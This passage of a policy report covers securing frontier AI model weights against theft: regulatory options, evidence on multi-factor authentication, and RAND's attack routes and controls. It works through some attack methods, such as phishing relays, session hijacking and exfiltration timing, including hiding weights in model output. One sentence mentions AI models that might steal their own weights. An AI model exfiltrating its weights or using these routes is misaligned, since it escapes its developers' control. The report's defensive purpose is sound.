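Like the texts on AI, these regimes use *prescriptive* rules, which name specific controls, or *outcome-based* rules, which state the result to be achieved, and several use both. Mitch and colleagues illustrate the difference with a university building that stores dangerous chemicals. A rule that every site must have a fence makes little sense on an open campus, but locks and guards at one building could satisfy a rule that outsiders must not reach the chemicals.

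The defence audit shows that compliance is easier to check when a rule is specific. NIST's list names MFA, so the auditors could test for it and count the contractors that lacked it. The list gives no minimum password length, so contractors, auditors and officials could all defend different answers. Contractors had chosen various lengths, including 9, 12 and 14 characters, while the Pentagon's own systems require at least 15. When the DoD Office of Inspector General recommended the 15-character minimum for contractors, the chief information officer's office objected that federal rules on this kind of information prohibited it. The inspector general disagreed.

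Outcome-based rules also demand more of the regulator, who has to judge whether each firm's security plan is good enough. That judgment is subjective and hard to make for thousands of firms. Small organisations also struggle with such rules. Some health care providers told auditors that they lacked the expertise for the risk assessments HIPAA requires.

Critics of prescriptive rules usually object that firms meet the listed requirements and stop thinking about security. One expert interviewed by Mitch and colleagues made this point, and the researchers worry that government rules for AI could encourage a "checklist mentality". Kirsten Davies, the Pentagon official who suspended the outside assessments, said that "Compliance doesn't equal security", because an assessment describes a company at one point in time.

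The payment card scanners support the box-ticking objection, since companies could pass a check and remain vulnerable. The defence and health care audits point to a different problem, which is that organisations had not implemented the required controls at all. A defence contractor that adopted MFA only to satisfy auditors would still have been safer than one that relied on passwords. Box-ticking is therefore a good reason not to rely on a checklist alone, but a weak reason not to require basic controls.

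The objection is stronger when attackers are skilled, because they can study a published checklist and look for what it omits. Mitch and colleagues therefore suggest combining the two types of rule for the most powerful AI models. Developers would have to implement a baseline of named controls and also achieve certain outcomes, such as preventing sophisticated state attackers from stealing the weights. That outcome is hard to verify, because an inspector who finds no sign of theft cannot tell whether the defences worked or a thief left no trace. Tests in which government hackers try to break in would give better evidence.

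### RAND's four options for AI developers

Mitch and colleagues turned these lessons into three possible regimes for AI and a fourth option without a regime.

Under government-enforced standards, Congress would pass a law giving a body in the Commerce Department power over developers of high-risk models. Developers' obligations would depend on the computing power used in training. Those using more than 10^26 operations, the same threshold as California's, would need a security plan against nation-state attackers and would face regular audits and government break-in tests. Developers of less powerful models would have lighter obligations, the lightest being registration, basic controls and self-certification.

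A developer that failed an inspection would first get time to correct the problem, for example 30 days for a critical failure. Fines for the worst violations might then start at $10 million and grow by $5 million a day, up to a cap such as 2 percent of annual revenue. A developer with $20 billion in annual revenue would reach its $400 million cap in about 11 weeks. The regulator could also halt training or deployment until the developer fixed critical problems.

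An extension of FedRAMP would require developers to get approval before federal agencies could use their models. Accredited outside assessors would test the developers' security, and the government could suspend or revoke the approval. More sensitive data would require stronger protection, starting at RAND's SL1 to SL3, then SL4, and finally SL5 for Secret and Top Secret work.

The top tier may be unrealistic for now, since RAND thought in 2024 that no one could yet achieve SL5. If the leaked assessment that placed OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below SL3 is right, both would qualify only for the lowest tier.

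Under industry certification, a consortium of developers would write the standards, accredit outside auditors and publish a register of certified models. Joining would be voluntary, but members would have to accept the consortium's decisions. A member that did not fix its failings could lose its certification, and the failings could be made public.

Under self-regulation with government help, developers would choose their own controls, and the government would offer the kinds of support that came up in RAND's interviews, such as intelligence about attackers.

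Mitch and colleagues rate the options as follows.

| Option | Security achieved | Likely compliance | Burden on developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government-enforced standards | High | High | High |
| Authorisation for federal use | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Industry certification | Medium-low | Medium-low | Low |
| Self-regulation with government help | Low | Low | Low |

The ratings are the researchers' judgements, based on their case studies and on the incentives each option would create. Some are debatable. For instance, the burden of industry certification is rated low in the study's summary but moderate in a more detailed comparison later in the study.

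The "high" rating for compliance with government standards needs the most caution. Defence contractors and health care providers were also under binding rules, and auditors found widespread failures among the organisations they examined. RAND's proposal differs from those cases in its programme of inspections and tests. If Congress passed the law but did not fund enough inspectors, there would be little reason to expect high compliance.

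Industry certification would draw on developers' knowledge of their own systems, which is better than a government agency's, and developers may follow rules more willingly if they helped to write them. But the consortium running the certification would need to attract members, and strict standards would discourage some from joining. The electricity industry's voluntary system had expert members and a shared interest in avoiding blackouts, but it still needed legal backing.

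### How AI developers differ from these sectors

The most encouraging difference is that far fewer organisations would be involved. A rule for the most powerful models might cover a dozen or so developers, compared with the 12,075 defence contractors on the inspector general's list and more than a million organisations under HIPAA. The 60 investigators who were far too few for health care would be enough to assign several to each developer. A regulator could inspect every company each year instead of drawing a sample, and could judge individual security plans. Mitch and colleagues also expect the small number of firms to allow closer and more tailored oversight.

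Cost should also be less of an obstacle for frontier AI developers. A bill of $593,800 could drive a small manufacturer out of defence work, but it is tiny compared with the cost of training a frontier model. Developers might still resist controls that slow down research, and the audits of other industries provide little evidence about this.

The attackers that AI developers may face are a reason for less optimism. The 2019 audit mostly tested basic measures such as MFA, passwords and software updates, which a developer would need even to stop ordinary criminals. A developer could pass the same audit and still be unable to stop a leading state-backed group. The closest precedent may be the programme for contractors that handle classified information. Its rules are detailed, companies can lose their clearance, and people who deliberately mishandle secrets can face criminal penalties. But Mitch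 and colleagues report no audit results for it, so it is unclear how well companies comply.

A high rate of compliance would also give less protection in AI. If 90 percent of hospitals protect their records properly, most patients are safer, but a thief who would settle for any frontier model needs only one poorly protected developer. The electricity grid has a similar problem, because one poorly protected company can put others at risk, so its standards had to cover every company. Authorisation for federal use and industry certification would both leave out developers that chose not to take part.

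Penalties could be harder to use when there are so few firms. A government can cancel one small contractor's work and hire another, but it might hesitate to suspend a developer whose models its own agencies rely on. Agencies' use of unapproved cloud services suggests that the temptation to overlook security rules for a useful supplier can be strong. Nuclear regulators have more leverage, because a power plant cannot operate without a licence. Among RAND's options, only government-enforced standards would provide similar leverage.

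Failures in AI security may also be harder to notice than blackouts. Congress gave NERC its powers after the largest blackout in the grid's history, but a state could keep a theft of weights secret. Legislators who waited for a similar event before regulating weight security might never learn of the first thefts.

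## Measured effects of requiring multi-factor authentication

Large websites can count how many users turn on multi-factor authentication (MFA), and some can also count how many accounts attackers still take over. Several have moved from recommending MFA to requiring it. Their figures let researchers compare optional and compulsory MFA more closely than audits of defence contractors do, although they cover individual users rather than firms.

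### Uptake when MFA is optional

Few people turn on MFA when they have a choice. In the second half of 2020, 2.3 percent of active Twitter accounts had it (WeLiveSecurity, 2021). A year later the share was 2.6 percent, according to the *Account Security* page of X, as Twitter is now called. *It's not actually that horrible* (Colnago, Devlin and colleagues, 2018) cites rates of under 10 percent for Google accounts and, in 2016, under 1 percent for Dropbox users.

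Many of these accounts contain little that their owners would mind losing, so the figures probably exaggerate how reluctant an engineer with access to model weights would be to adopt MFA. Colnago and colleagues asked people at a workplace, Carnegie Mellon University, why they had not adopted MFA. Of the 76 who explained, 17 thought their account didn't need the protection and 12 mentioned the time and effort.

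### Uptake when MFA is compulsory

GitHub, the largest site for sharing and developing software, announced in May 2022 that it would require code contributors to use MFA. An attacker who takes over a programmer's account can add malicious code to software that many others use. GitHub phased in the requirement from 13 March 2023, starting with selected groups of developers and administrators (GitHub, *Raising the bar for software security*, 2023).

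By April 2024, nearly 95 percent of the contributors who received the requirement in 2023 had enrolled in MFA, according to GitHub's *Securing millions of developers through 2FA* (2024). That figure leaves out many users, because GitHub gave priority to people whose privileges or actions could do the most damage and did not require MFA of people who only commented on other people's projects. Among all active contributors, including those exempt from the rule, MFA use rose by 54 percent. GitHub does not give the starting level, so the share who now use MFA cannot be calculated from this increase.

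GitHub also owns npm, a registry of code packages that programmers download. By December 2022, npm required MFA from maintainers of any package with more than a million weekly downloads or more than 500 other packages depending on it, according to GitHub's *Raising the bar for software security* (2022). An AI developer might similarly require MFA first for staff who can read the weights.

In 2021 Google began to enrol users in MFA automatically. *Making you safer with 2SV* (Kim, 2022) reports that it had enrolled more than 150 million people by February 2022. Google also required more than 2 million YouTube creators to turn on MFA by 1 November 2021 to access their channels (Fortune, 2021). Google's products have billions of users, and Kim does not say what share of all accounts had MFA afterwards.

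Twitter's users and GitHub's programmers differ in many ways besides the rule they faced, but Carnegie Mellon allows a comparison within one institution. The university required everyone on its payroll, including students with university jobs, to enrol in multi-factor authentication by April 2017, and made it optional for other students. By the deadline, about 75 percent of faculty and staff had enrolled, compared with about 20 percent of students.

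| Users | Rule | Uptake |
|---|---|---|
| Twitter, active accounts, late 2021 | Optional | 2.6% |
| Carnegie Mellon students, April 2017 | Optional, except for those with university jobs | About 20% |
| Carnegie Mellon students, three months later | Same | About 50% |
| Carnegie Mellon faculty and staff, April 2017 | Compulsory from that month | About 75% |
| GitHub contributors who received the requirement in 2023 | Compulsory | Nearly 95% |

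The student figures combine students who had a free choice with those who did not, so uptake among the former was probably lower than 50 percent. Faculty and staff also have different jobs from students and more sensitive accounts. Still, the timing suggests that the order itself had an effect. A notice from the computing department in late 2016 barely changed enrolment. About three months later, the university's provost, its chief academic officer, emailed everyone about the decision to adopt MFA, and enrolment among faculty and staff rose sharply.

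### Resistance and lost time

People who had to use MFA did not resent it much. Colnago and colleagues surveyed the university before the deadline (1,251 responses) and after it (796 responses). In the later survey, the odds of agreeing more strongly that MFA was annoying were 2.4 times as high among people required to use it as among voluntary users. Most respondents still found it easy to use, and people who had never tried it expected it to be harder than users said it was. Only about 13 percent of those invited replied, and few respondents were people who did not use MFA, so the surveys may have missed some of the strongest objections.

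Colnago and colleagues also cite earlier interviews at companies that had introduced MFA. Managers had worried about an outcry, but the interviewers found little evidence that users pushed back, particularly once MFA was mandatory. Managers at an AI developer could likewise overestimate how much their researchers would object.

MFA also takes users little time. *Empirical Measurement of Systemic 2FA Usability* (Reynolds, Samarin and colleagues, 2020) analysed about 37.5 million login records from the University of Illinois at Urbana-Champaign and the University of California, Berkeley, which both made MFA compulsory in 2018. It estimated the time users spent by multiplying the number of logins by the time each method took in earlier experiments. The average user spent about 23 minutes a year on MFA at Illinois and 16 at Berkeley, and about 90 percent of users spent an hour or less.

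Engineers at a developer might have to prove their identity much more often. A researcher who used a security key ten times a day for 230 working days would lose about six hours a year, assuming 9.7 seconds per use, the figure Reynolds and colleagues used for keys. That is unlikely to slow research seriously, so lost productivity is a poor explanation for missing MFA, though it may explain why developers resist tight access limits or isolated machines.

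Failed logins add to the burden on users. At the two universities, more than one in 20 attempts failed or ended early after the user had entered the right password. People usually got in within a minute or so, but for the worst-affected fifth of users, the next successful login typically came at least a day later. Some of them had probably stopped work, but others may have been locked out of something they needed.

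### How much MFA reduces account takeover

The best-known measurement comes from *How effective is multifactor authentication at deterring cyberattacks?* (Meyer, Burt and colleagues, 2023), which studied accounts that companies and other organisations give to their staff and customers. All the researchers worked at Microsoft, which sells the login service studied.

The researchers started with accounts that showed suspicious activity between 22 April and 22 September 2022. Specialists reviewed a sample of those accounts' sessions and found 1,525 compromised accounts with MFA and 15,195 without it. The specialists could not examine every account, so the researchers estimated total compromises using random samples of all accounts, a method epidemiologists use for under-reported events.

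| | Compromises reviewers found | Estimated total | Share of all such accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| With MFA | 1,525 | 59,414 | 0.0079% |
| Without MFA | 15,195 | 7,085,925 | 1.0071% |

The reduction in risk is 1 − 0.0079/1.0071, or 99.22 percent. Much of this figure depends on how the reviewed cases were scaled up to estimated totals. Reviewers found about ten times as many compromised accounts without MFA as with it, but the estimated totals differ by a factor of about 119. The larger factor comes from the estimate that reviewers saw one in 39 of the compromised accounts with MFA and only one in 466 of those without. If those rates are wrong, the 99 percent is wrong too, although the tenfold difference in the reviewed cases would still suggest a large effect.

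MFA was not assigned at random, either. An organisation that turns it on probably also updates its software and trains its staff, and some of the benefit may come from those practices.

Meyer and colleagues reduced these problems by also looking at accounts whose passwords had leaked. In a sample of 128,000 of these accounts, 7,861 had MFA and an attacker had definitely tried the stolen password. MFA stopped 98.6 percent of those attacks. This is better evidence for an AI developer, which has to assume that some of its engineers' passwords will leak.

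Google's automatic enrolment produced a smaller effect. Kim reported 50 percent fewer compromised accounts among the enrolled users, and 9to5Google quoted the company as saying the comparison was with people who had not enrolled. Google published no counts, so outsiders cannot check the figure.

One likely reason for the difference is that Google already asked for extra proof when a login looked suspicious, whether or not the user had chosen MFA, so the comparison accounts were protected by more than a password. Users whom Google enrolled automatically may also have been less careful than people who turned MFA on themselves. The 50 percent figure could be a better guide to what a requirement adds at an organisation that already screens logins.

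Most organisations would struggle to measure the effect of requiring MFA. Reynolds and colleagues had records of stolen passwords at Illinois but could not tell how many account takeovers MFA had blocked. A successful login to a compromised account might have come from its owner or from an attacker who had tricked the owner into approving it, and a failed login might have been an attacker giving up or an employee mistyping a code. The researchers did find that passwords were stolen at the same rate as before, as one would expect, since MFA limits what a thief can do with a password but does not stop passwords from leaking.

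### Text codes, app prompts and security keys

How well MFA protects an account depends on the kind of second proof. *Evaluating Login Challenges as a Defense Against Account Takeover* (Doerfler, Marincenko and colleagues, 2019) compared different kinds at Google, using more than 350,000 real attempts to break into accounts between February and May 2018. The study examined login challenges, which are extra proofs that Google requests only when a login looks suspicious. MFA uses several of the same methods but requires them routinely.

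The attempts came from automated programs, criminals who had collected passwords with fake login pages, and attackers targeting particular people. The last group was small, with 453 challenges on 214 accounts. The researchers counted an attack as prevented if the attacker did not pass the challenge, even if the attacker gave up or tried a different one.

| Type of proof | Automated attacks stopped | Bulk phishing stopped | Targeted attacks stopped |
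|---|---|---|---|
| Code by text message | 100% | 96% | 76% (±6 points) |
| Prompt on a phone | 100% | 99% | 90% (±9 points) |
| Code from an authenticator app | 100% | 94% (±7 points) | Too few cases |
| Security key | 100% (±25 points) | 100% (±28 points) | 2 of 2 attacks |
| Naming the last login location | 100% (±28 points) | 10% | Too few cases |

Login prompts and text-message codes both stop programs that try stolen passwords in bulk, but prompts work better when a person is behind the attack. Doerfler and colleagues suggest this is because a prompt shows the device and location of the login attempt, so an alert user can refuse it. Text codes also stay valid for longer, and an attacker can sometimes persuade a phone company to hand over the victim's number.

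Meyer and colleagues found a smaller gap at Microsoft. Attackers with a leaked password got past text codes 1.66 percent of the time and past Microsoft's authenticator app just under 1 percent of the time. Meyer and colleagues describe text codes as 40.8 percent less effective, but that figure compares failure rates. Both methods stopped more than 98 percent of the attacks.

The column on targeted attacks is the most relevant to model weights. Its block rates may be tolerable for one person's email, but they offer poor protection for a file that any of several accounts can open, because an attacker needs to get into only one. Suppose he has the passwords of five engineers and tries each account once, and the outcomes are independent. His chance of getting into at least one account is about 75 percent with text codes (1 − 0.76^5) and about 41 percent with prompts.

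The attackers in this group were not especially powerful either. *New research* (Thomas and Moscicki, 2019), a summary of the research, describes criminal groups that offer to break into an account for about $750 and may keep trying for more than a month. Even the weakest attacker in RAND's scheme, with a budget of up to $1,000, could afford that fee.

### Phishing-resistant MFA in practice

Security keys blocked every attack at Google, but the sample was tiny. The margin of error for bulk phishing is 28 percentage points, and there were only two targeted attacks. Thomas and Moscicki add that nobody who used only security keys fell victim to targeted phishing during the investigation, but they don't say how many such users there were.

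The stronger argument for security keys is their design. A fake page that relays logins to the real site can get past text codes, app codes and prompts, but not a security key, because the key works only at the genuine web address and does not rely on the user to check it.

Keys are also easier to use than the alternatives. At Illinois and Berkeley, logins with keys of this type failed about 0.7 percent of the time, compared with 7 percent and 12 percent for text codes. The key logins also took about half as long.

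Yet few people choose security keys. Among Twitter users with MFA in late 2020, 79.6 percent used text messages and 0.5 percent used a security key, according to *Twitter reveals surprisingly low two-factor auth (2FA) adoption rate*, silversurfer's security forum repost of figures from Twitter's report. Keys accounted for less than 1 percent of MFA logins at Carnegie Mellon and Berkeley, and less than 4 percent at Illinois. Price may be one reason. Students at Illinois had to pay $10 to $40 for a token, while faculty could get one through their departments and used them more.

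If a rule asks only for "MFA" and users can choose the method, most will therefore use text codes and prompts. The EU code of practice asks only for MFA, while the Frontier Model Forum's advice specifies phishing-resistant MFA. Text codes and prompts stop most targeted attacks on a login page, but phishing-resistant MFA stops nearly all of them.

GitHub encouraged, but didn't require, *passkeys*, which build the same protection as a security key into a phone or computer. Users registered nearly 1.4 million passkeys between July 2023 and April 2024, and the share of people relying on text messages fell by almost a quarter. GitHub still accepts text codes because some developers have no other option. An AI developer with a few thousand employees can avoid that problem by buying everyone two security keys and turning off the other methods.

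Switching off weaker login methods, such as text codes, is necessary because an attacker can ask the user for a code even if the account also has a security key.

### Account recovery and stolen sessions

Even a security key protects only the login itself. People lose keys and phones, so every organisation needs a way to let them back in, and attackers can use it too. *We've Disabled MFA for You* (2023) describes a review of the help pages of 1,303 websites and tests of the recovery process on 71 of them. On many sites, access to the account's email address was enough to bypass MFA or turn it off, so MFA added little protection against an attacker who had stolen the email account.

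The help desk is often the weak point in workplace MFA. About 5 percent of users at the two universities that Reynolds and colleagues studied obtained temporary codes that let them skip MFA. Staff at Illinois confirmed callers' identities with details such as part of a bank account number, which an attacker might find out. They refused people who couldn't answer, and some of those callers hung up in frustration. Help desks are under pressure to be lenient, which helps an attacker with a convincing story. A developer could require engineers with access to weights to replace a lost security key in person, with a manager present.

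Attackers can also steal a *session token*, a piece of data that a website gives the browser after login so that the user doesn't have to log in again on every page. Malicious software that copies the token can let an attacker in without a password or a second proof of identity. *Advancing Honeywords for Real-World Authentication Security* (2025), a paper on detecting the use of stolen passwords, cites the 99 percent reduction in risk but notes that phishing and session hijacking can still get past MFA. Phishing-resistant MFA prevents the phishing but not the session hijacking.

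Shorter sessions reduce the damage from a stolen token but are less convenient. Berkeley let users skip MFA for 30 days on a device they had already used, and 70 percent of its logins used this option. Anyone who took over such a device would also have skipped MFA. Reynolds and colleagues suggest allowing this for less sensitive systems and asking for MFA sooner on sensitive ones. Tying the token to the device is a more thorough remedy, because a copy won't work elsewhere. GitHub was investigating this in 2024.

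None of these sources measures how often attackers now use each route. The Google data are from 2018 and the Microsoft data from 2022, so criminals have had time to adapt to MFA. The 99 percent figure may well be lower today, particularly for text codes and prompts. The argument for security keys is less likely to be out of date, because it is based on their design.

### From users to firms

GitHub achieved 95 percent because it controls the login page and could set the terms for contributing code. A frontier developer has the same power over its own systems, so its managers can require a security key for access to the weights. Getting staff to comply should be relatively easy, because the login software can enforce the rule and an engineer who objects has fewer alternatives than a volunteer on GitHub.

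A government that requires MFA from AI developers can't enforce it as directly as GitHub can, because it does not run the developers' login pages. Most of the defence contractors that auditors assessed did not enforce MFA, although their contracts required it. The platform figures don't show whether a law would persuade a developer's managers to act.

The figures also count only people's accounts, but some of the accounts that can read weights belong to programs. An automated training job has nobody to press the button on a security key when it loads a model. Developers have to protect such accounts in other ways, such as by limiting which machines can use them. A company could truthfully report that 100 percent of its staff use MFA while an old program's password still gives access to the weight files.

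## Which controls could stop weight theft: expert estimates and technical standards

MFA protects logins, but many routes to the weight files don't involve one. Nobody has measured how well other controls prevent weight theft, because there is no public dataset of thefts. The available evidence consists of expert judgement, most of it collected by RAND, and two sets of technical controls that build on it.

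### How RAND estimated the threat

RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights*, the 2024 study that defined the security levels, lists 38 attack vectors (routes to the weights) in nine categories. The last column of the table follows from how MFA works and does not come from RAND.

| Category | Routes | Example | Does MFA help? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running unauthorised code | 4 | Attacking software that lacks the latest updates | Rarely |
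| Compromising existing logins | 4 | Tricking an employee with a fake login page | Yes |
| Undermining the access control system | 4 | Finding a flaw in its encryption | No |
| Bypassing the main security system | 3 | Finding a less secure copy of the weights | Rarely |
| AI-specific attacks | 5 | Training an imitation on the model's answers | Rarely |
| Unusual access to data or networks | 3 | Picking up signals that hardware gives off | No |
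| Physical access | 7 | Breaking into a data centre | Rarely |
| Supply chain attacks | 3 | Tampering with code that the developer uses | No |
| Human intelligence | 5 | Bribing or blackmailing an employee | No |

The researchers included a route if they found evidence that it had worked against a real digital system. Without public evidence, they included it if several experts said it had happened, or if most of the experts who commented thought it was new but likely.

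Experts then scored each route's feasibility for each of the five attacker classes, from 1 (low) to 5 (high). The researchers showed them draft scores, asked for corrections and held workshops where the experts could debate. The published scores are rough averages. Most experts commented on only a minority of the routes, and RAND encouraged them to focus on the scores they thought were wrong.

A score estimates the chance that a single operation succeeds against an average technology company. RAND put an amateur's chance of exploiting a flaw in the software that trains and runs a model at under 20 percent, and the most capable state's at over 80 percent. Money explains part of the difference, because *zero-days*, flaws unknown to the software's maker, sell for between $10,000 and $2.5 million. An amateur with $1,000 cannot buy one, and a crime syndicate with $1 million can afford some of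 them. A leading state finds its own and can reuse them, so each additional attack costs it little.

RAND counted an attack as successful if it brought the attacker closer to the weights, even if other steps remained, so these percentages are not the chance of losing the weights. If a theft takes three steps and a state has an 80 percent chance at each, the state completes all three only about half the time (0.8³ = 0.51). Repeated attempts raise the chance that at least one succeeds. If 20 amateurs make independent attempts, each with a 10 percent chance, that chance is about 88 percent (1 − 0.9²⁰).

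The scores are more useful for ranking threats than for forecasting them, because nobody has checked them against outcomes. Experts agreed fairly well about weak attackers and ordinary hacking, but much less about states, spies and break-ins. Their main agreement about AI-specific attack routes was that the uncertainty was large. RAND suspects that its scores are too low, since states keep their best methods secret. The scores also describe the situation in 2024, and Nevo expects AI models to make less-resourced attackers increasingly capable.

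RAND used the scores to assign each defence to the lowest security level whose attackers score above 1 on the matching attack route. If a score of 1 means a chance of success under 20 percent, as the example suggests, a company could reach SL3 without a specific defence against an attack that a crime syndicate might pull off almost one time in five. In its analysis, RAND concludes that eight routes are likely feasible only for states, but in the study's introduction it gives the number as about a dozen.

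### Which controls come first

RAND's experts agreed more easily on which measures to list than on which were most effective. The lists therefore show the order of adoption, not of effectiveness. In the table, "within a year" is RAND's estimate from 2024.

| Control | Where it enters RAND's 2024 lists | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| MFA | SL1; hardware keys for sensitive access at SL2 | Short; most companies have some form of it |
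| Centralised copies | SL2, stricter at SL3 | Within a year |
| Outside attack testing | SL2, much more demanding at SL3 | Within a year |
| Fewer authorised people | SL3 | Within a year |
| Interfaces that resist copying | SL3 | Within a year |
| Insider-threat programme | SL3, stricter at SL4 | Within a year |
| Two-person authorisation | SL3 | No estimate; Anthropic announced it in May 2025 |
| Egress limits built into hardware | SL4 | No estimate; may need changes to data centres |
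| Confidential computing | SL4 | Within a year; longer for an SL5 version |
| Network isolation | SL4 for stored weights, complete at SL5 | Years for a complete version |

### Logins and devices

MFA stops a thief who has only a stolen password. It does not stop an authorised insider, who can log in legitimately, or an attacker who exploits a software flaw to run commands, without logging in, on a server that already has the weights in memory. It also does not stop supply-chain attacks. If a developer's staff install a code library that contains malicious instructions, those instructions run with the same access as the program that uses the library.

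Attackers can also get past weaker forms of MFA. RAND cites a phishing service that does this for $400 a month, which an amateur could afford. RAND therefore recommends hardware keys at SL2 for sensitive interactions with the weights.

Device checks verify the machine as well as the person using it. RAND's SL3 list includes 802.1X, a standard that requires a laptop to authenticate before it can join the network. A thief with an engineer's password and security key would then also need a company machine. But the check doesn't stop malware on the engineer's work laptop, because that laptop is a company machine.

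The same idea works for chips. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a first draft of a standard for the highest security level, would require AI chips to prove their identity and which firmware (built-in software) they are running before they exchange data. Checks on laptops and chips take almost no time from researchers, but chips with the right features take years to develop.

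### Fewer people and fewer copies

Cutting the number of people who can read the weights leaves an attacker with fewer employees to bribe, threaten or deceive. If each authorised person had a one in 1,000 chance per year of stealing the weights or letting a thief in, the chance of at least one failure in a year would be about 63 percent with 1,000 authorised people and about 2 percent with 20. The true rate is unknown. The real benefit is probably smaller, because a spy who learned the 20 names would concentrate on them.

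When a developer counts who can access its weights, it has to include everyone with exceptional access. Experts told RAND that even in well-defended systems, a few people in operations or legal departments may have "break glass" access to all the encryption keys for emergencies or compliance. Staff in some of these departments know little about technology, which makes them good targets. For SL5, RAND proposes having no alternative way to recover keys, so a developer that loses a key also loses the data it protects.

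Limiting weight access to a list of approved people hinders research more obviously than any other control, and RAND's experts disagreed about it for that reason. A researcher who is not on the list has to go through a colleague who is, or use a restricted interface.

Centralising copies of the weights prevents theft of a copy that nobody is guarding. RAND calls it a prerequisite for many other controls, since a company cannot monitor files it has lost track of. At SL2, the weights are stored only on servers, not on staff devices, and the company monitors copies across its network. At SL3, the company manages the copies centrally on dedicated machines.

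A commercial developer needs multiple copies of the weights because every group of inference servers needs its own. Centralising therefore means putting all the copies on a limited number of systems under the same rules, so a flaw in those rules could expose every copy. Centralising mainly disadvantages researchers who like to work on their own hardware and partners who want to run the model themselves.

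### Two-person authorisation

Requiring a second person's approval prevents one dishonest engineer, or one hijacked account, from exporting the weights. A workflow can enforce this by waiting for the second approval, or a stricter system can split a cryptographic key so that neither person can decrypt anything alone. Thiergart and colleagues accept either method but require at least one of the two people to have passed the strictest vetting.

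Two people can still conspire. The US standards agency NIST suggests rotating the pairs so that a thief cannot count on being paired with a friend. Busy colleagues may also approve requests without reading them, and a software flaw can let an attacker bypass the approval step.

Requiring a second person's approval slows work more when people need it often. Exporting weights should be rare, so an hour's wait would hardly matter. A researcher who needed approval for every experiment would lose much more time, and an automated training job that loads weights throughout the day could not run under this rule. NIST also warns against requiring two people in emergencies that call for an immediate response to protect the public.

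### Insider-threat programmes

RAND's experts broadly agreed that insiders are a significant risk. An insider-threat programme tries to identify them through vetting, monitoring and reports from colleagues. The SL5 draft sorts staff into five tiers. The lowest tier requires baseline checks, while the top two require interviews with the employee and their referees. Monitoring increases with each tier. A team from security, legal and human resources can suspend someone's access when warning signs appear.

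NIST notes that some kinds of insider crime often follow visible trouble at work, such as ongoing conflicts with colleagues. A programme that looks for such signs has a fair chance of noticing a disgruntled employee, but less chance of noticing an agent whom a foreign state has placed in the company and told to behave well.

Private companies also cannot investigate people the way governments can. Thiergart and colleagues describe their tiers as the closest that private companies can feasibly get to government clearance, and leave open whether that is enough. Nevo suggests that better screening may require changes to employment law, and points to US nuclear regulation as a precedent.

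These controls slow hiring, reduce privacy and may make research culture less open. At the higher levels, RAND's experts disagreed most about measures that harm productivity, collaboration and culture. The SL5 draft does not yet include measures aimed specifically at AI models that might steal their own weights, but it says many of the defences against states should also work against such models.

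### Interfaces that resist copying

For SL3, RAND wants authorised users to reach the weights only through software that makes copying harder. That software should offer only simple functions and contain as little outside code as possible, because every extra function could introduce a flaw. An engineer could then fine-tune or test a model without being able to save it to a disk.

This control works against both a dishonest insider and an outsider who has taken over an insider's account. It fails if the interface has a flaw, and it cannot prevent distillation. RAND's SL3 list therefore also includes a limit on how many requests one login can make.

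Researchers who study a model's internal workings need more than its answers, so a simple interface would prevent some of their experiments. Developers would have to either build extra functions for them, which would give attackers more to exploit, or give them direct access somewhere more secure.

### Egress limits

An egress limit assumes that a thief may get in, and makes it slow to get the file out. A model with one trillion weights, stored at 8 bits each, takes up 8 trillion bits, or 1 terabyte. The transfer time is the size divided by the speed:

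- At 10 gigabits per second, 8 × 10¹² / 10¹⁰ = 800 seconds, or about 13 minutes.
- At 1 megabit per second, 8 × 10¹² / 10⁶ = 8 million seconds, or about 93 days.

A thief can shorten the transfer time by compressing the weights. Rounding each weight from 8 bits to 4 halves the file, usually with some loss of quality, and rounding to 2 bits halves it again with a greater loss. A thief can also send different parts of the file through several channels at once.

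| Bits per weight | File size | One channel at 1 megabit per second | Ten such channels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1 terabyte | 93 days | 9.3 days |
| 4 | 0.5 terabytes | 46 days | 4.6 days |
| 2 | 0.25 terabytes | 23 days | 2.3 days |

A limit on outbound data has to apply to the combined total from all systems that hold the weights, because a cap on each connection does little if a thief can open many.

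The delay is useful only if someone notices the theft in time. RAND says that most intrusions by advanced groups such as state actors go undiscovered for years, so 93 days may not be enough. To make stealing a terabyte take a year, the developer would have to limit outgoing data to about 250 kilobits per second, or half that if the thief compresses the weights to 4 bits.

RAND's experts argued heatedly about these limits. Some thought them extremely useful and compatible with normal work, while others thought them ineffective and very harmful to legitimate use. Some of that disagreement may come from picturing different systems. A group of servers that produces 50,000 tokens per second, at about 4 bytes per token, sends out 1.6 megabits of text per second. A thief who hid the weights in a tenth of that output would need about 19 months to take a terabyte. If the developer ran 20 such groups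 and the thief took a different part of the file from each, the theft would take about 29 days.

Images, video and training across several sites all need far more capacity. In common methods of distributed training, the sites repeatedly exchange updates that contain one number for each weight. With a trillion weights at 8 bits each, one uncompressed update would be as large as the model and take 93 days to send at 1 megabit per second. Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that their limit might make such training infeasible. They speculate that sites could exchange updates once a day on encrypted disks.

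At SL4, RAND recommends enforcing the limit on outgoing data in hardware, because an attacker who controls a server's software could switch off a limit set in software. Even with a hardware limit, a thief could carry the weights out on a disk, so the building needs searches and a ban on personal devices. An attacker could also still distill the model by training another one on its outputs.

### Outside attack testing

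Red-teaming, in which hired attackers test a system, finds weaknesses in the other controls but does not itself stop theft. RAND's SL2 list requires outside reviews. SL3 requires an elite external team with substantial funding and access to the system's design and code. This team also tests what an insider could do. At SL4, testers repeatedly try to steal the weights, by hand and with automated tools.

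A failed test attack is weak evidence of security, because the testers may have had less time, money or skill than a real attacker. Nevo argues that commercial testers cannot replicate the advanced techniques that states use. He wants the National Security Agency, the CIA and US Cyber Command to run test attacks on important AI systems every quarter, and developers to quickly fix the critical flaws these tests reveal.

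Testing costs money but takes little of researchers' time. In *AI Security Priorities*, leaders from industry, government and civil society ranked specifications for top-tier red-teaming as the second most cost-effective priority. The paper discloses that three of its authors work for Irregular, a company that sells such tests.

### Confidential computing

The SL5 draft describes a version of confidential computing in which the weights arrive encrypted and only the AI chip can decrypt them. The rest of the server, including its main processor and operating system, never has access to the unencrypted weights.

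RAND's experts overwhelmingly agreed that confidential computing, which protects weights while they are in use, was a strategic next step, but the technology was not ready for production in mid-2024. It was still unfinished in 2026, when the participants in *AI Security Priorities* ranked it fourth in importance. Thiergart and colleagues found that the protections in Nvidia's Blackwell chips partly depended on the server's main processor, and that manufacturers did not claim to defend against physical attacks on the hardware.

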